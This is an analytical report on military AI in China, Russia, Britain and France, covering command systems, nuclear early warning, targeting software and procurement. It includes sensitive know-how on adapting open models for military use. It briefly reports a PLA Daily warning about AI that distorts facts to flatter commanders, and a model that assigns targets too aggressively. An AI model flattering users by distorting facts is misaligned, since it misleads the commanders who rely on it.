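| July 2024 | 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer | Nvidia V100 or A100 | McFaul and Bresnick |
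| October 2024 | Models to adapt on a military office network | Zhipu's GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range, for a unit in Anhui | DeepSeek and others | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | 16 chips for a laboratory that models infrared and electromagnetic signatures | Nvidia H100, with DeepSeek and Qwen | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | Translation, document drafting, flight-path and image analysis | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
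| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek and Qwen | IANS |
| May 2026 | Software development and AI agents on a network without internet | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |

The January 2026 request comes closest to command and control, but it was for servers for use in development work. The May 2026 document was only a request for comments. On the adoption ladder, both fall between stated interest and contract. The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

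A unit with four open-weight models on one isolated network can compare them on its own documents and keep the best. The Pentagon, by contrast, struggled to replace a single closed model in Maven.

Private companies have won most of the DeepSeek contracts, according to Cheung and Lau, even though established defence firms lead in CSET's broader count. This may be because adapting a free model takes less capital and fewer specialists than building one. One of the biggest winners is Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker that is cleared for classified projects and builds its machines mainly around processors from the Chinese company Huawei. Its defence contracts are worth tens of millions of renminbi (10 million is about $1.4 million) and are all for AI hardware, since the model itself is free to download.

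PLA researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Supporters at the National University of Defense Technology say that it could combine radar, satellite and drone data during electronic warfare, and that it runs on less advanced Chinese chips. Other military researchers have found that its response times fluctuate, that results are hard to reproduce when the network is under stress, and that tests have used too few samples. One complaint is that the V3 model sometimes assigns targets too aggressively, though it is less aggressive than the models in Payne's crisis games.

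DeepSeek released its R1 and V3 models at the same size, 671 billion parameters. Yet Cheung and Lau report that experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy considered R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and the "more compact" V3 better suited to them. Even at 4 bits per parameter, either model takes up about 336 gigabytes, far too much for a small drone.

A drone needs a much smaller model, and Chinese researchers often make one by distillation, training it on a larger model's answers. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters story, describes more than 80 papers and patents on such work, some of it using American models. In one research project, members of PLA Unit 96941, which handles intelligence and cyber warfare, wanted a model that could interpret their sensitive source code, but they could not run a foreign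 one on classified material. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run entirely inside military networks. Another team, at the Academy of Military Sciences, distilled a target-recognition model to run on tactical hardware and tested it in a simulated operation with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

### Where chip controls bite

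The United States has banned exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China since September 2022. The ban makes it harder for Chinese companies to train new models, but it has much less effect on the PLA's ability to run existing ones.

A headquarters may need little hardware to run a military language model. Tianji, from the Chinese company DataExa, offers mission planning and the allocation of forces. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, by chinatechnosphere, estimates that its 130-billion-parameter version runs on six Huawei Ascend chips, which an export ban on American chips does not affect. Each chip has 64 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 384 gigabytes. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 260 gigabytes, which leaves 124 for the text the model is working on.

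PLA-linked researchers still want American hardware. Over two years, the PLA's defence technology university and seven civilian universities with close military ties filed 35 patent applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100, compared with 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend. Reuters could not tell whether they had bought the chips before the US export ban. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024), by Datenna, a company that sells data on China, found no significant fall after 2022 in the number of AI chips that PLA-linked bodies acquired. But Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao of the defence technology university told Reuters in 2024 that the restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

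Nvidia, which has an interest in selling chips, says China has more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications. McFaul and Bresnick reply that commercial laboratories build China's best models, many of them on American-designed chips, and the PLA then adopts those models. Slowing the laboratories would therefore slow the PLA too. The two positions are compatible, because Chinese chips may well be enough for today's command software while the quality of the next model still depends on which chips its developer can buy. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way to license exports of a newer chip, the H200.

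Luong's *Two Loops* similarly argues that open models reduce the computing that Chinese companies need to put AI to use. A military that expects to fight the United States has more reason than a factory to worry about a lag, since a factory can wait six months for a better model.

### Lessons from Maven

The Chinese military press follows Maven closely. In October 2026 China Military Online carried a *PLA Daily* article by Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin, *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("The US military uses the Maven system to drive its intelligent transformation"). They write that Maven went from a demonstration to permanent infrastructure for joint command when it became a program of record. They credit it with removing barriers between the American services' data, and cite foreign media reports that it shortened the time from detection to strike to minutes in the war with Iran.

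Zhang and Li then list its weaknesses. Jamming, city buildings, camouflage and deception reduce its accuracy. Storing so much secret data in one place creates a security risk. The volume of output may overwhelm commanders and make their decisions worse. Allies' data laws also complicate sharing. Zhang and Li warn about misidentification in general but do not mention the school in Minab.

Zhang and Li rely on foreign reports, so their paper is poor evidence of how Maven performs but better evidence of how the PLA might respond to it. PLA doctrine calls for paralysing an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command systems. Probasco and colleagues note that the Pentagon considers this approach China's likely "principal theory guiding its way of war". An opponent could exploit three of the weaknesses on the list (susceptibility to jamming, susceptibility to deception, and concentrated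 data). The PLA would have the same weaknesses if it built a similar system.

According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA also sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officers. But an officer who cannot draw up a good plan may not notice when the system proposes a bad one. In June 2026 the *PLA Daily* warned of a "severe threat" from AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). Such a model would do the most harm to a commander whose staff were already afraid to disagree.

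Purges have worsened the shortage of experienced commanders. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Five of the six members Xi Jinping appointed in 2022 are now gone. Lim argues that Xi distrusts the commanders and hopes machines will make up for them. This is an inference from the timing of the purges, and the PLA's interest in AI long predates them. But the purges undercut the *PLA Daily*'s promise that an experienced commander will always have the final say.

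### From the commission to the launch units

The Central Military Commission also controls China's nuclear weapons. Since the purges, its only members have been Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline official who has never commanded troops in the field.

The best recent survey of AI in these forces is Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). China publishes few details of its nuclear command structure, so Saalman relies largely on a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research centre. In a conventional campaign, the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, would work within a joint command. A nuclear order would most likely bypass that command and go directly from the commission to the launch units, to save time. The main command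 centre is in Beijing, and subordinate command posts are underground, on the road or in the air.

Warning data appear to take a different route. Joint command posts in the military regions are supposed to collect and analyse data from over-the-horizon radars, radars against stealth aircraft and low-flying cruise missiles, and early-warning satellites, all of which China is thought to be building. If so, software that a regional command post uses mainly for conventional war could affect what the commission believes about a nuclear attack, even if AI plays no part in the launch order.

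Early warning is becoming more important to Chinese nuclear policy. A government white paper on arms control from November 2025 lists strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities of China's nuclear force. It also repeats China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A country with that policy and poor warning has to plan to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, so a false alarm does little harm. Good warning would let its leaders move their missile launchers to safety, or fire before the enemy's warheads land. Planning to fire that early would expose China to the danger the United States has faced since the Cold War, that a false alarm might lead to a real launch.

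Saalman lists many Chinese systems that use or may use AI, based mostly on technical, media and industry reports. Very few of them belong to nuclear command itself:

| What AI does | Chinese examples in Saalman's survey | Part of nuclear command? |
|---|---|---|
| Guides and manoeuvres missiles | DF-26 missile, hypersonic glide vehicles | No, it works after the launch decision |
| Supports awareness and decisions | Radars, early-warning platforms, H-6N and H-20 bombers | The warning systems are, but the bombers carry out orders |
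| Simulates and models | Jilin-1 and Taijing-4 satellites | Only if their data reach warning staff or planners |
| Lets craft operate alone or in swarms | GJ-11 and BZK-005 drones, CJ-10 cruise missile, unmanned boats and submarines | No |

A DF-26 can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and better guidance makes it more accurate with either. That may worry an opponent, but it doesn't change how leaders decide whether to launch. AI in an early-warning radar matters more for nuclear command because it can affect whether leaders think they are under attack. Saalman's list does not show how much the radars depend on machine learning or whether anyone uses the results for nuclear warning. Public evidence shows only research and stated interest in using AI for Chinese nuclear command itself, though its use in early warning may be further along.

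### A change of wording

In 2021 China told the United Nations that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control, without specifying which. Its joint statement with the United States in November 2024 was more precise, naming the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its white paper of November 2025, China returned to broader wording, saying that people should take ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. The official English version also introduced the term "human primacy".

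Saalman thinks the change leaves China's position ambiguous and open to further revision. The new wording could also cover more than the old, since nuclear weapons are surely relevant and control of a weapon system may include more than the decision to use it. China has not withdrawn the 2024 commitment, but it could have given a clear assurance about nuclear weapons by repeating the earlier wording, and it did not. China has also declined to endorse the declarations of the Responsible AI in the Military Domain summits, one of which stresses human control over nuclear weapons.

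### Better warning or weaker deterrence

Chinese experts disagree about whether AI will make nuclear war less likely. A 2018 report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University in Beijing, summarised by Saalman, contains both views.

The optimistic argument is that nuclear-armed states mistrust each other and often cannot guess each other's intentions, and that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information about what the other side is doing. A scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce the risk of misjudgement. AI could also help inspectors check whether states are keeping to arms control agreements.

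But reconnaissance that reassures one state may leave another vulnerable. China's ability to retaliate depends partly on keeping its mobile missile launchers hidden. Chen and Zhu worried that the United States would use AI to track these launchers, and pointed out that it would not need to find them all.

As a hypothetical example, suppose China has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each, and American missile defences can stop ten missiles. If the United States can find and destroy half the launchers in a first strike, 50 missiles survive and 40 get through. If AI raises that share to 90%, only ten survive and the defences can stop them all, so China's threat to retaliate would no longer be credible.

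Chen and Zhu, like Shanahan, thought this could tempt a government to fire first, and they also feared that states would rush unsafe AI systems into service to keep up. They suggested protecting the launchers with measures such as attacks on the enemy's sensors, AI-generated deception and harder missile silos. They recognised that some of these measures could cause accidental escalation, since a state whose sensors suddenly fail may conclude that an attack has begun.

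Another scholar, Lu Chuanying, argues that leaders may not know why an AI-enabled nuclear control system has reached its conclusion, and may start to doubt it during an emergency. This problem would remain even if nobody could track the launchers. It would weaken the case for better warning, because leaders might not believe a correct warning.

Many of these writers draw on American research, so their fears may partly reflect the American debate rather than Chinese war plans. Still, the two arguments depend largely on whether China's ability to detect an attack improves faster than America's ability to find Chinese launchers. China can improve its detection by building radars and satellites, but its experts can only estimate how well America can find the launchers.

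## AI in Russian command systems

The Soviet Union feared that a first strike could destroy its ability to retaliate, a worry Chinese experts now have about their own country. It built the Perimeter system to send the order to retaliate even if its leaders were dead. The public evidence shows only old automation in Perimeter, though some writers count it as AI. Russia's clearest progress with AI is in conventional command, in the war in Ukraine.

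### Perimeter

A Russian launch order would normally go through an automated system called Kazbek. According to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a portable Kazbek terminal, the "nuclear briefcase". Missile command posts have permission to fire once they receive a code from at least two of the three. Perimeter is the backup in case an attack destroys Kazbek and the command systems of the missile forces, navy and air force.

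Perimeter entered service in 1986. As Ryabikhin describes it, a central complex monitors many measurements from its own sensors. After a nuclear attack and a decision to retaliate, Perimeter launches command missiles, which are modified intercontinental missiles with powerful transmitters. In flight, they broadcast the launch order to all surviving missiles on land and in submarines. The American Emergency Rocket Communications System used much the same idea.

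The vaguest part is who or what makes the decision. Ryabikhin writes that "Russia concludes" an attack has happened and decides to respond, where "Russia" could mean an officer or a program. Popular accounts usually mention seismic, light and radiation sensors, but Ryabikhin names none and warns that most of what people know about Perimeter comes from rumours in the Western press. It is also unclear who switches the system on, how long it waits for word from the leadership, and what happens if its sensors disagree.

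Perimeter could fire missiles even if everyone at the missile units were dead, but officers elsewhere could still make the decision. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, writes in an undated article for the Russian International Affairs Council that a human always remains in the chain, though he thinks full automation is technically feasible. Samuel Bendett, an analyst quoted by Fox News, sees Perimeter's survival as a sign that Russia prefers semi-automatic systems. The head of the missile forces, General Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was on duty. Its details remain secret, and both Stefanovich and Bendett are giving informed opinions as outsiders.

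The claim that Perimeter uses AI seems to have grown stronger as it was repeated. Ryabikhin mentioned "some unconfirmed information" that the system's central component was based on AI software. In 2023 Wehsener and colleagues wrote that Perimeter was "likely reliant on AI-driven software", but they cited Ryabikhin and offered no new evidence.

No reliable public source shows that Perimeter uses machine learning. It would not need to, because engineers in 1986 could have written a rule by hand, such as "if sensors detect nuclear explosions and all links to the General Staff are dead, alert the duty officers".

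Russia may have secretly upgraded the system. A paper quoted in Defense One (2021) found that the Russian military saw AI and autonomy as key to a reliable second strike and better early warning. That motive makes an upgrade plausible, but the finding is evidence only of stated interest on the adoption ladder.

### Early warning and the command centre

Russia's early-warning system has been in operation since 1970, and its designers wanted as much automation as possible. They first planned to let operators watch the satellite images and judge for themselves whether a missile had been launched, but later removed this channel. According to Ryabikhin, they reasoned that highly qualified specialists had written the algorithm and kept testing it, while an operator had less training and might be affected by emotion.

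In the Russian system, a warning moves from one threat level to the next automatically. The operator reports it through a separate channel, and can argue there that it is a mistake and should go no further. This is a weaker check than having a human in the loop, because if the operator is unsure and does nothing, the warning goes through instead of stopping.

People still judge some missile warnings. The European Leadership Network commissioned a 2023 survey of Russian writing, *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, which quotes a Russian account of a launch detected by radars and command posts. Personnel made "the final decision on the validity of the launch". Knowt's study notes on the survey identify this as a North Korean launch in March 2022. Staff presumably had more time to assess it than they would have if missiles were heading for Moscow.

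The algorithms Ryabikhin describes were developed by modelling what an enemy might do, and they have had trouble with natural phenomena. For some time, the sun caused errors in one of them. Hardware has been a bigger problem. At the end of 2014, Russia had three old warning satellites. One had malfunctioned, and the other two could monitor for only a few hours a day. Better software could have done little about these gaps in coverage. Russia has since invested in new satellites and radars.

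*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) reports that Russian analysts see AI as particularly valuable for working with radar data because they consider the risks of a malfunction comparatively small, though some still worry about its effect in a crisis. According to Knowt's notes, the Russian officer Andrey Zhuravlev argued that people can no longer process the volume of radar imagery and that neural networks should do it. These proposals do not show that warning staff use such networks.

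Stefanovich writes that "elements of AI" already support decisions about Russia's nuclear forces. But the missile forces' encyclopaedia, which he cites, counts expert systems as AI, and these can run on hand-written rules.

The National Defence Command and Control Centre in Moscow, which opened in December 2014, has a separate section for nuclear forces. Ryabikhin's account mentions no AI, but it describes a new generation of the nuclear command system, due after 2016, that could send orders directly to missile launchers and give some missiles new targets in flight. This would help carry out an order faster once someone had made the decision, and ordinary automation could do it.

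The best-documented research is on maintenance. In 2018 Russian researchers published a neural-network model, tested on air conditioners, that predicts how much longer parts of a missile system will last.

### Poseidon

Discussions of Russian nuclear AI often mention Perimeter alongside Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead. Wehsener and colleagues describe Poseidon as autonomous. Radio signals hardly penetrate seawater, so a vehicle that has to cross an ocean underwater must do much of its own navigation.

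But Poseidon is a delivery system, so its software would matter only after someone had ordered the attack, as would the guidance of China's DF-26 missile or AI that might guide the Avangard hypersonic glider. Poseidon is therefore not evidence that Russia has handed nuclear decisions to a computer, though Stefanovich points out that it could still be dangerous if it malfunctioned or met another country's drones.

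### From a failed network to Svod

Since the early 2000s, Russia's defence ministry has wanted a single automated system to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of its conventional forces, much like the Pentagon's plan to connect its services. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar, describes how the ministry wrote standards and adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, but never got the full system working at the front.

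The tactical part, known in Russian as ESU TZ, went into production by 2018. Its data links were unreliable and easy to jam. In August 2026, the military commentator Alexei Leonkov argued in Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's newspaper, that the system was too complex and required the army to refit everything from armoured vehicles to radios.

Russian soldiers in Ukraine made do with civilian apps. They marked targets in AlpineQuest, a map app for hikers, and shared live drone video on Discord, a chat service for gamers. In early 2025, a version of AlpineQuest with hidden spyware circulated among them and sent out their locations. Russia banned Discord in 2024, but many units kept using it because they had nothing as good.

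Volunteers and civilian engineers then built replacements. The most successful is Glaz/Groza, which an unknown developer created in 2023. A drone pilot puts a crosshair on a target and clicks. Glaz, the program on the drone's controller, works out the coordinates and sends them to a tablet or laptop running Groza. Groza uses firing tables to calculate the range and angles for the gun. When the first shell lands, the pilot marks the impact and Groza corrects the aim.

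CSIS reports that this cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. But none of these steps requires machine learning, and much of the gain came from connecting a drone to a gun and automating the arithmetic.

The ministry's own attempt, Svod, combines satellite data, aerial photographs and intelligence reports in a shared picture for tactical units. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced it in August 2025, and the "Centre" group of forces tried it that autumn. In December he declared the trial a success and planned to introduce Svod in all groups of forces by September 2026, according to www1.ru (2025). 112.ua's *Russia's 'Svod' AI System* reports that the first units were due to receive it in April, five months before that deadline.

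The ministry says it met the deadline. Deputy Defence Minister Dmitry Shcherbinin told the newspaper Kommersant on 24 November 2026 that all six groups had used Svod's tools "to one extent or another" in September, which could mean a few dozen users in a group or thousands. He said the next task was to add users. The same day, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported only that the six groups had "tested" the system.

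Officials also describe Svod's function differently. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that in July the commander of the Centre group told Belousov that Svod had made automated fire on the enemy possible. Shcherbinin insists that it provides awareness and passes on information but is not an automated system for commanding troops. Both may be right if Svod automatically sends target data to a gun crew that still decides whether to fire.

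The commander added that units using Svod gave only positive feedback. This probably reflects the pressure of reporting to a Russian minister more than the quality of the software, since American soldiers found many problems with their own new command system in ten days in the desert.

Svod's AI may be modest. *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*, a paper from NATO C2COE, a military research centre in the Netherlands, concludes from public reports that the AI mainly filters data and ranks targets. The paper also warns that jamming could quickly make Svod less useful if the system depends on central servers or fast data links.

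### Drones, documents and the evidence for them

Russia's military AI is most advanced in drones. Some attack drones can recognise a target and steer towards it. A senior officer in Russia's drone forces said that drones carried out up to 80% of fire missions and that Russian forces struck about 300 targets a day. CSIS reports that Russian military specialists rate their computer vision and other sensor software at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, where 9 means proven in use.

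The army is also collecting data to improve these models. In August 2025 staff showed Belousov software that gathers drone reports and video and links them to each pilot's personal number. Instructors can track each pilot's progress, pilots cannot easily invent hits, and developers get training data from real combat. The ministry released the video of this visit, so it is partly propaganda, but the system it shows is sensible.

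The same specialists rated their language software much lower, at 1 to 3, which means early research. CSIS found early in 2026 that the military had no certified language tools in use. There was a clear need for them, since commanders spent more than 55% of their planning time preparing and approving documents.

By November the ministry was reporting that more than 2,000 people in over 35 central military bodies had access to a reference system based on a large language model (Khomyakov, 2026, *Russia's Defense Ministry Expands AI and SVOD Adoption*). More than 1,400 used a separate platform for AI agents, some of which draft regulations and make presentations. This is office work rather than battlefield command, but both tools handle restricted documents.

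| Software | Latest public claim | Who makes it | Stage of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaz/Groza | Relatively widespread by August 2025 | CSIS, from open sources | Use in operations |
| Drone database | Working at one command post in August 2025 | Defence ministry | Test or early fielding |
| Svod | Used to some extent by all six groups in September 2026 | Defence ministry | Use in operations, scale unknown |
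| Language-model reference system | Over 2,000 users in November 2026 | Defence ministry | Fielding in central offices |
| AI agent platform | Over 1,400 users in November 2026 | Defence ministry | Fielding, location unclear |

### Cheap models and slow institutions

Open-weight models have helped Russia a great deal. Russian developers adapt France's Mistral, China's Qwen, America's Llama and the YOLO family of vision models for military use, and run them on their own closed networks. Adapting existing models spares Russia the cost of training a large one from scratch.

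Commercial hardware also makes integration easier. Glaz runs on the controllers of Chinese DJI and Autel drones and on Android tablets, so units can add it to equipment they already have. Platform-GNS, a free Russian toolkit, lets defence companies and military schools train vision models without writing code. A version for target recognition runs on Russian processors.

Western sanctions make advanced chips harder to get. As in China, this hampers training large models more than running small ones. Neither CSIS nor Saltini measures how much the lack of chips holds the military back. Saltini reports that the war and sanctions have driven away talent and reduced investment in commercial AI, while the state can keep paying for military projects. This state funding protects the old defence institutes better than the civilian engineers who have written much of the useful software.

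CSIS blames Russia's difficulty integrating AI into command systems more on organisation than on technology. Cheaper models do not solve the organisational problems. The state institutes that design command systems are good at missiles but slow at software, and they often collect users' requirements on paper questionnaires before they start. Several bodies also own different parts of the data.

Svod also doesn't change who is allowed to decide. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, relays a Forbes report that Svod is meant to compensate for rigid top-down command and a shortage of experienced junior officers. But if it shows a battalion commander a gap in the Ukrainian line that will close in 20 minutes, and permission to attack takes an hour, the commander will still miss the opportunity. Svod could even make matters worse if generals use their better view of the battle to make decisions they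 would otherwise have left to others.

Still, Russia is often good at spreading a tool once it works. Artillery students at a military academy now learn to use Glaz/Groza, and a drone school teaches it in a ten-day course.

### Russian views on AI in nuclear decisions

Russian officials and experts generally agree that people should make decisions about nuclear weapons. According to Knowt's notes, Karakayev distinguishes an "automated" system for sending launch orders, which needs people, from an "automatic" one, which does not. He says Russia's system is automated and that AI will not replace the officers on duty. Yury Anoshko, who heads a company that works on early warning, accepts AI for calculations and for diagnosing faults in radar stations but, citing the film *Terminator*, wants people to make any decision based on a warning.

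Saltini finds that the extent of human control is still debated in Russia, and that the government discloses little about it. Russia voted against the UN's 2025 resolution on human control of nuclear command.

Stefanovich worries less about a machine that launches missiles than about officers who would still assess the attack and give the order, but would get all their information from software. The automatic warnings Ryabikhin describes already come fairly close to this, even without machine learning.

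Stefanovich also thinks that Russia might reconsider giving machines the authority to retaliate if relations between the nuclear powers became much less stable. He wrote this before New START expired.

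## AI in British and French command systems

In December 2025 the French armed forces ministry signed a three-year agreement for AI models and software with Mistral, the French company whose open-weight models Russian developers have adapted for military use. Two weeks later, Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a three-year agreement with Palantir, the American company that builds Maven. Britain has put an American platform at the centre of its decision-support software, while France is paying to keep models, computers and experts under national control. Neither government has said much about AI in nuclear command.

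### The Digital Targeting Web

In May 2025 the British government promised more than £1 billion for a Digital Targeting Web to connect the sensors and weapons of all its armed services. For example, a sensor on a ship or in space might detect a threat, and an F-35, a drone or a cyber attack would then disable it, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*. The Strategic Defence Review, published a few days later, set a 2027 deadline for the web.

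RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* (2025) explains that building the web is mainly integration work, because most of the necessary software already exists in separate parts of the armed forces. The web is not a single system, and the programme has no defined end. Officials told companies that they wanted to increase the "scale, pace and precision" of targeting by 2030, but that goal has no number attached, so almost any improvement would meet it.

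RUSI lists several obstacles other than the price of AI. The command in charge can coordinate the services but has little power to compel them. The web's teams would have no dedicated funding until 2027, the year of the deadline, which favours large companies that can afford to wait. The secret-level cloud, which would store the data, appeared to have missed two deadlines already. The ministry also has no complete list of its own networks and systems, which makes them hard to connect.

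The schedule seems to have slipped. In 2025 the government aimed for a basic version by the end of 2026 and full operational capability a year later. But in *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), the UK Ministry of Defence lists bringing the web to "full operating capability" among its investments for 2030 to 2035. Any version delivered in 2027 will probably be partial.

The plan provides £1.8 billion for the web and £5.5 billion for the "digital backbone" beneath it over the four years to March 2030. The backbone money pays for secure networks, data centres, cloud platforms, applications and cyber defence, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2026). The plan's specific AI investments are much smaller:

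| AI investment | Four-year sum |
|---|---|
| Taskforce RAID, for quick projects such as automated planning and combining intelligence | £100 million |
| Project FRONTIER, for decision-support software and preparation for more advanced AI | £100 million |
| Applications to help land commanders decide | £80 million |
| Analysis of underwater surveillance data | £20 million |

These add up to £300 million, or about 4% of what Britain plans to spend on the web and backbone. The comparison understates AI's share, because the web and other programmes also include AI. Still, as with the US Army's new command system, connecting everything costs far more than the AI itself.

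British commandos tested a first version of the web in Norway, and hundreds of soldiers used it in Exercise Arrcade Strike in May 2026. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *UK DIP 2026* that an air vice-marshal promised an "incremental uplift" by the end of the year. The web is therefore at the test stage of the adoption ladder.

### Project ASGARD

The British Army has gone further with Project ASGARD, which links drones, armoured vehicles, artillery and missiles through shared data and AI so that soldiers can find and strike targets sooner. The Army tested parts of it in Estonia in May 2025, during an exercise involving more than 2,500 British soldiers. By June 2026 the British force stationed in Estonia was using the system, which counts as fielding, though with only one force and not in combat.

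The Army spent £100 million on ASGARD over two years, and the investment plan adds £370 million by 2030. The plan says that ASGARD has cut the time the force in Estonia needs to detect a target, decide what to do and strike, and that it lets the Army do this "faster than any adversary".

But the plan gives no before or after times. A useful figure would come with the start and end points of the measurement, the number of targets the soldiers had to handle, whether anyone was jamming their radios, and an error rate. The comparison with adversaries is even harder to support, since Russia's Glaz/Groza software already takes only a few minutes in a real war.

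The new radios and data systems that would extend ASGARD's network to the whole Army are due only between 2030 and 2035. The plan also promises an army "ten times more lethal" but doesn't explain how to measure that.

### Britain's agreements with Palantir

The new Palantir agreement is worth £240.6 million, or about £80 million a year, and runs from April 2026 to March 2029. ITPro's *MoD targets 'integrated' data-driven armed forces with £75m Palantir deal* reports that an earlier one was worth £75 million. The government also signed a broader agreement with the company in September 2025, according to TechRadar's *Palantir to continue UK Ministry of Defense work in new three-year deal*.

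The UK Ministry of Defence's official notice, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), covers continued licences and support for software behind "strategic, tactical and live operational decision making". This is good evidence that British forces already use Palantir's software in operations, though the notice does not specify the operations or the number of users. Every three months, the ministry will check whether the platform is available and meets each programme's requirements, how fast Palantir responds to problems, and whether the company keeps its social commitments. None of the published measures directly covers the accuracy of the software's results.

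The ministry awarded the contract without competition. In UK Defence Journal's *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award*, the defence minister Luke Pollard gives two legal grounds for this. The first is that, for technical reasons, only Palantir could supply what the ministry needed, with no reasonable alternative. The second is that changing supplier would have brought in incompatible software and caused "disproportionate technical difficulties". Pollard added that no ministers or former officials with prior links to Palantir had taken part in the process.

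Critics reply that the ministry's own earlier choices left it with only one possible supplier. *Land and Expand*, a legal commentary on an earlier award in 2022, cites a rule that the lack of competition must not come from "an artificial narrowing down" of what the buyer asks for. Pollard's second ground partly supports this criticism, because a customer that cannot change supplier without serious trouble depends on its current one.

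An invented example shows how this dependence affects the price. Suppose a rival offered equivalent software for £60 million a year, £20 million less than Palantir. Switching would save the ministry £60 million over three years, but if moving its data, tools and staff to the new platform cost £100 million, staying would still be cheaper. Palantir could charge another £13 million a year before switching saved money.

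Another worry is that Palantir or the American government might restrict the software in a crisis where British and American interests diverged. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic shows that a supplier and a customer can disagree over terms of use even when they are in the same country. On the other hand, the agreement makes British systems compatible with the Palantir software used by NATO and other allies, alongside whom Britain expects to fight any major war. Britain already depends more deeply on the United States for the missiles on its nuclear submarines. But relying on an American data platform fits awkwardly with the investment plan's promise of a "sovereign" targeting web.

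### France builds an agency

France created a defence AI agency, AMIAD, on 1 May 2024. Its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, described it to members of parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025). AMIAD is meant to bring back in-house some of the digital expertise that the ministry had bought from outside for decades. It builds some tools itself, pays companies for others and develops some jointly, partly because the ministry's secret data cannot circulate freely.

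AMIAD started with about 50 experts from existing teams and had 105 people at its main site in January 2025. It planned to hire 300 by the end of 2026, according to AASSDN's *Innovation : AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense*. Rondepierre expects many of them to leave for large technology companies eventually. The agency controls only part of the roughly €2 billion that France plans to spend on military AI by 2030, because the procurement directorate still runs many programmes.

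The agency's first products were modest, including GénIAl, a chatbot for ministry staff, and an aiming aid for a gun that shoots down drones. For command, the agency works on what Rondepierre calls AI in "considered time", which helps staffs understand and run operations, including logistics. Pendragon, a project begun in 2025, is supposed to produce a command system for a unit of only drones and robots.

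France also has a data platform for headquarters, Artemis.IA. Theatrum Belli's *Intelligence artificielle militaire : le GICAT plaide pour un déploiement opérationnel accéléré* summarises a report by GICAT, the land defence industry's trade association. The report cites Artemis.IA as an example of AI for command posts that handle classified information. GICAT's members sell such systems, and the mention does not show how many command posts have Artemis.IA or how well it works.

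Airbus has a contract to add AI to military information systems it has already delivered. Janes describes one of Airbus's existing products, Spationav, which monitors the French coast through sensors and cameras at 105 sites.

In April 2026 French deputies adopted *Amendement n° 450* (Pouzyreff and Vignon, 2026), which added a sentence to the country's military spending plan about integrating AI throughout the forces, from data collection to decision support. They rejected *Amendement n° 194* (Martinez, Boccaletti and colleagues, 2026), which would have encouraged a sovereign French capability to connect sensors and weapons through AI, much like Britain's web. The rejection is weak evidence about French plans because an opposition party proposed the amendment.

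### A French model on an American-built machine

AMIAD and Mistral signed a first protocol in March 2025. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision-making* reports that the ministry notified Mistral of the full three-year agreement on 16 December. The agreement lets the armed forces and several public bodies use Mistral's models, software and services. *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026) reports that the models will run on French infrastructure and that Mistral will train them further on defence data.

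The ministry has a classified supercomputer for this kind of work. It is also named Asgard, a French acronym for a sovereign architecture for generating AI, but is unrelated to the British project. France's Ministère des Armées (2024) called it the most powerful classified AI supercomputer in Europe when ordering it. Asgard opened in September 2025 at Mont-Valérien, just outside Paris. It has no internet connection, and only French citizens with security clearance may maintain it. French defence companies can also use it.

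However, the ministry ordered the machine from a partnership between the French company Orange and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise. An American supplier could not read the data on a disconnected computer or switch it off remotely, but France may still need foreign parts to repair or replace it. The ministry announced a separate plan to develop French expertise in such machines for the longer term.

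A domestic model has a similarly limited advantage. France could run a foreign open-weight model on Asgard, and no foreign company could withdraw it. The main benefit of using a French company is access to its engineers. Mistral's engineers can adapt a model to secret data and to material that few of the company's other customers need, such as satellite images that record many wavelengths of light. Mistral is also subject to French law, and a foreign government is unlikely to stop it from helping.

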